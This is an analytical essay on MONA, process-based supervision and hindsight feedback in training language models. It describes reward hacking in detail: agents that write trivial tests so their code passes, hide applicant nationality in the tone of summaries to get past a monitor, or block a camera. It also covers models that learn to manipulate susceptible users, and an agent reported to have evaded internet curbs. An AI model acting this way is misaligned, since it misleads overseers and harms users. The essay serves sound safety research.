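In their paper on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight simulation addresses sycophancy but object that it invites multi-step reward hacking. In one of their experiments, such hacking came back when approval depended on how an episode played out. For future models with superhuman abilities, they expect it to be safer to keep judging responses before their effects are known and to deal with single-step hacks by other means. They suggest scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge work they couldn't reliably check alone, for instance by having a second AI system look for mistakes.

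The objection applies even if the chatbot has only one conversation with each customer, because the customer can take the second step. A chatbot scored on later satisfaction can do well by describing televisions truthfully, but it might also do well by persuading people that 4K resolution is all they wanted, so that they are satisfied with the wrong television. The customers in Liang and colleagues' experiment had a fixed requirement, which left little room for that strategy. Long-term user satisfaction, which OpenAI proposed to give more weight, has the same weakness. It would penalise the invented trial, but it could reward an assistant for making its users depend on it.

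The disagreement is partly about which systems to worry about. Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots that misled customers about a single purchase, whereas Farquhar and colleagues are preparing for models whose plans people can't follow. For a shopping assistant with limited abilities, showing the rater a simulated purchase seems better if nobody can give the rater the facts beforehand. The case for doing so weakens as a model gets better at changing what its users want.

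In Liang and colleagues' theory, hindsight works because the forecast doesn't depend on the answer being rated. A developer could keep that advantage without simulating or observing any consequences, by giving the rater an independent estimate of how often tablets help tired people. The rater would still judge the answer before its effects are known, but the answer's claims would have less influence on the rating.

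### How much harm does looking good do?

Holden Karnofsky accepts that process-based training doesn't solve this problem, but he considers it less dangerous than power-seeking. As Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Karnofsky argues that a tendency to make proposals look better than they are isn't the kind that leads an AI system to escape human control. Training on real consequences could instead reinforce small acts of power-seeking because they work. A flattering answer about iron may harm the person who asked, but it doesn't give the model money, computing power or influence over its developers.

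Byrnes mostly agrees, though he expects the tendency to get worse. An AI that has to justify its proposals will first learn to explain them clearly. Its explanations may then become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative and, where the auditors can't check them, deliberately false. He still thinks this is much less bad than the AI manipulating the auditors into helping it escape, but he worries that skill at winning over auditors might carry over to other kinds of manipulation.

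Liang and colleagues have some evidence on whether such habits spread, though it concerns truthfulness, not power-seeking. They trained a Llama-3-8B model only on shopping conversations, then tested it on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers. Training on immediate judgements lowered its accuracy on question-answering examples from 57% to 50%, while training with hindsight raised it to 58%. On a test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the score moved from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate judgements and to 0.667 with hindsight. These changes are mostly small, but they suggest that a model rewarded for misleading customers may become less reliable in other areas.

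Karnofsky's comparison would be more convincing with evidence that training a model to impress its raters doesn't also make it more willing to deceive people for other purposes. Even if he is right, the smaller of the two dangers isn't necessarily acceptable, because bad medical advice that a rater likes can do serious harm even if people never lose control of the model.

Supporters of hindsight feedback would need to test it where a model could exploit it. The test would need customers whose preferences can be influenced and who return for further conversations, and it would need a measure of their welfare other than their satisfaction. If welfare kept rising along with ratings under those conditions, Farquhar and colleagues' objection would be much weaker.

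Supporters of foresight would need to show that better oversight catches the errors that RLHF produces. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of AI assistance for human evaluators had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Researchers could test this by rerunning the shopping experiment with raters who judge before the purchase but have the product list and an AI critic. If a chatbot trained this way served its customers as well as the one trained with hindsight, developers could reduce the flattery without rewarding a model for what its advice leads people to do.

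## Does the process-based description still hold for conversations, tool use and repeated training?

RLHF on a single answer counts as process-based because nothing in the world responds between the model's action and its score. But many models now hold long conversations, search the web and operate other software, and companies retrain them on ratings from people who used earlier versions. In all of these settings, something can respond before the score arrives, so the process-based description fails unless the developer arranges the scoring to preserve it.

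The three questions about scoring unit, evidence and credit get different answers depending on the setting:

| Training | Scoring unit | Judge's evidence | Reach of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response, rated before use | Response | The text | That response |
| A conversation rated as a whole | Conversation | The text, including the user's replies | Everything the model wrote |
| An agent's transcript, judged at the end | Whole transcript | The text, including the results of earlier actions | Every action |
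| A rating by a user who followed the advice | Response | The text and what happened next | That response |
| Repeated training on user ratings | Response | The text, read by someone an earlier model may have influenced | That response, in each round |

### Conversations

Suppose the tired person and the assistant exchange five messages each, and a rater gives the whole conversation one score. All three answers change. The unit is the conversation, the evidence includes the person's replies, which are consequences of the assistant's messages, and the update credits the assistant's opening message with everything that followed. If the opening message persuades the person to trust the assistant over their doctor, the later messages will show a contented user, and the opening message will get some of the credit for that.

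Rating whole conversations has the advantage, though, that it can reward a message for improving later ones. A good assistant might begin by asking whether the person often gives blood. The question contains no advice and may seem odd, but it could make the advice three messages later much better. A score for the whole conversation can reflect that improvement, whereas a rater who sees only the question has to work out in advance how it might help.

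A developer can keep the training process-based by treating each of the assistant's messages as a separate action. The rater reads the conversation so far, compares two possible next messages and never learns how the person responded to either. As in Byrnes's procedure, the update covers only that message, so the model can learn how to treat a user who trusts it too much without being rewarded for causing that trust.

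In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is poor evidence of how often this would happen in a real product, but it suggests that a developer who reads a sample of ordinary conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

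### Tools

Now suppose the assistant can search the web and make appointments. It looks up clinics, opens one clinic's page, books a blood test and tells the person when to turn up. A judge reads and scores the whole transcript, including the search results and the clinic's confirmation. All three answers change again, because the judge sees the results of earlier actions and the score is also credited to the first search.

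How much this matters depends on what the tool affects. If the search engine only returns pages from a stored copy of the web, nobody reacts to the query. Credit still passes back through several replies from the environment, so the training isn't short-sighted in MONA's sense, but it doesn't pass through the real-world consequences that Byrnes's rule is about. A booking, by contrast, changes the clinic's calendar, and an email can change what its recipient thinks.

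Developers can't assume this isolation will hold. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that on 20 September 2026, during an OpenAI training run, an agent that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web got questions through to a public chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with internet access blocked.

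The strict remedy is to judge every action before the agent carries it out. A commenter asked Farquhar and colleagues what that would look like for an agent that operates a computer, and Shah recommended something slightly looser: let the overseer see the immediate result of each action before scoring it. His example was an agent that is trying to book a restaurant table and clicks on "Menu". An inattentive overseer might approve the click beforehand but would probably notice the mistake once the menu opened. (Shah thought the agent would manage without this, since the overseer would approve of going back and wouldn't make the same mistake immediately.)

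This relaxes the condition that nothing responds before the score, but it allows only one screen of response, and credit still stops at the action. That seems harmless for a click that opens a menu. But Shah also suggested much larger steps, each containing perhaps a hundred such actions. In a hundred clicks, an agent could make a booking and also edit the page on which the overseer checks it. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely smaller than the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous, which may allow only small steps for a very capable agent.

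A developer might prefer to watch for bad behaviour and penalise it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, until a scanner for malicious code catches it. If the developer trains against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, since the profits still reinforce the emails. Under MONA, compressing the code would bring no extra reward unless the overseer saw some use in it.

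### Users who have tried the advice

If a company asks people to rate an answer a month after they read it, the unit being scored and the span over which credit is assigned stay the same. The only difference is that raters can now consider what happened after they read the answer, but this is enough to make the training no longer process-based.

A company may not know which kind of rating it has, since a thumbs-up looks the same in the data whether or not the user has tried the advice. It could keep only the ratings given within a few seconds, before users had time to act on the advice. Those ratings would best fit MONA's sense of approval, but they would also be the easiest to get by sounding confident.

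### Repeated training

Teams often repeat RLHF with comparisons of the newest model's responses. Between rounds, the deployed model can change the people who will rate its successor if they are users, but it has little effect on paid annotators who never use the product.

Suppose users are at first indifferent between a plain answer and one that begins by praising their question. The Bradley-Terry gap is 0, so they choose the answer with praise half the time. After some months with a model that praises everyone, they expect praise, and the gap has grown to 0.5, so they now choose that answer about 62% of the time. The next reward model learns this preference, and the next language model praises people more.

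In each round, the score covers one response, the rater sees only text, and the credit stops at that response. The rater's taste has changed, which changes the answer to only one of the three questions, the one about the judge's evidence. This fits rather awkwardly, because taste isn't quite evidence.

These updates don't directly give a model an incentive to change people's tastes, because the new ratings reinforce only the new model's responses, not the old responses that altered the users. Drift can still happen as a side effect, and it may do just as much harm.

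The incentive to change what users like can return through the company's decisions. If a company compares versions by their thumbs-up rates, as OpenAI has done, and a trial lasts long enough for a version to change what its users like, the company may choose the version that most changed users in ways that raised its ratings. The company is then scoring a whole version of the model, and the credit covers everything that version did during the trial. Choosing between versions this way has much the same effect as training on the changes in users, even though no gradient is computed through those changes.

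### The same scores with different credit

For conversations and tool use, an obvious precaution is to score every message or action separately. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether that is enough to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In three environments, they compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, using the same scores for each step and varying only how far back credit for a score could reach. In the discussion of their blog post, they call the reach of credit a "semi-orthogonal axis" to process-based feedback, meaning that a developer can choose the two more or less separately.

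In the test-writing task, a copy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem. Another copy scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The first copy then wrote code and was scored on the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

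The test scores had a tenth of the weight of the code scores. Suppose, with invented pass rates and no length penalty, that the agent's code passes 70% of a varied set of tests and 100% of a trivial set. Both sets are correct, so both earn 0.1 when the agent writes them:

| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Credit to the tests, ordinary RL | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
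| Varied | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests. MONA is indifferent between the two sets.

The experiment by Farquhar and colleagues followed this pattern over ten runs with different random seeds. The ordinary agent scored higher on its own tests and worse on a separate set of good tests that it never saw. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Skipping the sort also saved eight characters, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. The MONA agent sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent usually repeated one test ten times and wrote code that returned a constant.

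Both agents tried such strategies during training, so lack of opportunity doesn't explain why the MONA agent avoided them. Each of the ordinary agent's tests was correct, so reading them one by one wouldn't have exposed the problem.

### A loan applicant's nationality

The loan task gave the agent a reason to hide information. The agent read a fictional loan application, wrote a summary and then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. Another language model monitored the summary and penalised any mention of nationality, including indirect hints.

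Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality would be useful. They labelled each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. Finally they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Nationality therefore predicted the label perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A decision that matched the label scored 1 and any other scored −1, so the best average score without nationality was

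0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

In five runs for each method, the MONA agent reached roughly this limit. The ordinary agent got close to a perfect score, which should have been impossible without using nationality. The monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 for both agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The ordinary agent had conveyed the information through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described this as "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent wrote that she had "very little disposable income" and recommended careful consideration. Changing the nationality on many applications greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but made no difference to the MONA agent's, so nationality was causing the ordinary agent's decisions.

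One experiment suggests that the monitor did not cause the agent to hide its use of nationality. The researchers had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention it, and still encoded it in the tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, and that this tendency shaped which strategies it tried. The incentive to use nationality came from the decision score, which ordinary reinforcement learning passed back to the summary.

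A summary that sways any reader needs no help from the agent's own later decision. To check whether the two steps really cooperated, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in training the ordinary agent had little advantage, so its summaries worked on an outside reader too. Later it did much better than the frozen model, which suggests that it had learned to write hints that it was especially good at reading.

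### Blocking the camera

The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then get both into the hole. Each box in the hole added 1 to the reward, and each move subtracted 0.01. If the intended solution took 5 moves and blocking the camera took 15, the total rewards would be 0.95 and 1.85, so an agent that planned far enough ahead would block the camera.

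In this set-up, the researchers could vary the horizon, which is the number of steps of reward used to train each action. They also supplied an approval score computed from a policy that did the task as intended. When the horizon was one step, as in MONA, and the approval was accurate, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera.

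With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without any hacking. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. This is encouraging but hard to use, because a developer who doesn't know the trick can't know how many steps it takes.

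With a longer horizon, rewards beyond the cut-off also affect the agent's incentives indirectly. They influence what the agent will do in its next few steps, and the rewards from those steps do count. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be milder than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but say it is hard to predict.

In another test on the grid, they applied MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera. Training removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. MONA can therefore undo a hack that an agent has already learned, at least in a world this simple.

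Rewarding earlier steps for later results doesn't always produce hacking. The researchers built another environment in which two agents, each with a private limit on what it could pay, bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny. The agents did explore some ingenious signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to indicate a high limit and 0.01 to indicate a low one. But they settled into bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the complicated training set-up and call the results inconclusive. They designed the three successful environments so that hacking would appear and be easy to see, so those results show that step scores can fail but give little evidence of how often they do.

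### Letting a frozen model finish the task

So far the two methods used the same evidence but differed in how far credit for a reward extended. Farquhar and colleagues also tried the reverse in the loan task, keeping the training short-sighted and changing the evidence. They gave each summary to a frozen model, let that model decide on the loan, and used the score for its decision as the approval for the summary.

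The reward hacking returned when the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone. Training no longer credited the summary with the score from the agent's own later step, so the agent couldn't coordinate with that step. But it could still earn approval by influencing the frozen model to complete the hack.

The frozen model carried out the second step of the hack, as a customer could under hindsight feedback. The experiment used a single artificial task in which using nationality was certain to be rewarded, so it is better evidence that the failure is possible than that it would be common in a shop or a clinic.

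### What does short-sightedness cost?

An agent trained with MONA will usually look worse than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, because it isn't trained to maximise the total score used to compare them. In the loan task it earned less than half of the possible score, which is acceptable because the rest could be earned only by discriminating between Welsh and English applicants. In the coding task it scored lower but did better on a set of good tests that the researchers had kept out of training. A developer without such tests would see only the lower score and might reasonably prefer the other agent.

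These experiments therefore don't show how much MONA would reduce performance on tasks where the score is mostly sound. When a commenter asked for evidence from tasks not chosen for their hackability, Farquhar and colleagues agreed this would be useful. They had first tried more realistic settings, but found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models.

The steps may also become less coordinated. Another commenter compared MONA's steps to successive generations in an economic model, each of which looks after its own welfare and can only predict what the next will do. One generation may undo another's work or try to limit its choices. Similarly, the assistant could choose a clinic in one step, then start the search again in the next because it has a slightly different view of what the overseer wants. Farquhar and colleagues hope that a competent overseer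 will prevent most of this by approving of steps that fit a longer plan, but they accept that a bad enough overseer might not.

MONA also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent might have goals that differ from its reward, and it might take a single action that commits its later steps to pursuing those goals. Training wouldn't reward it for that action, but the kind of agent that does well in training might take it anyway.

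### When approval has to be learned

The camera experiments used approval computed from a policy that already did the task correctly. Real developers don't have such a policy; if they did, they wouldn't need to train one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this ideal overseer with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers on sampled episodes. One predicted the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

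| | Ordinary RL | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The columns aren't comparable, even though they seem to show that learned approval keeps the safety and destroys the usefulness. The figures for ordinary reinforcement learning and ideal approval come from data that the original MONA team released, after training runs of about a million steps. Heath's figure for learned approval comes from a run of 1,536 steps, around 650 times shorter. It is the best result from several pilot runs, most of which used only one random seed. Heath attributes the low figure to too little training.

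The zero in the last column is also less reassuring than it looks, because in about 88% of cases the agent neither did the task nor blocked the camera. Blocking the camera and then moving both boxes takes more skill than moving one, so an agent that can rarely move one box has had little chance to cheat. Heath makes this point too, and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

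The classifiers learned from labels on sampled episodes, some of which ended well and others in a hack, so their approval drew on past results even though they scored each new action in advance. The same difficulty arose with the opaque predictor used by Ought's business adviser. It matters less in this case because the labels separated intended behaviour from hacking. However, a developer could make such labels only after recognising the hack, and MONA is meant for hacks that nobody has recognised.

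Heath's code is public, and the obvious next experiment is to run the learned approval for a million steps with several seeds. The pilot was too short to show whether the agent would learn the task, learn to block the camera or keep failing.
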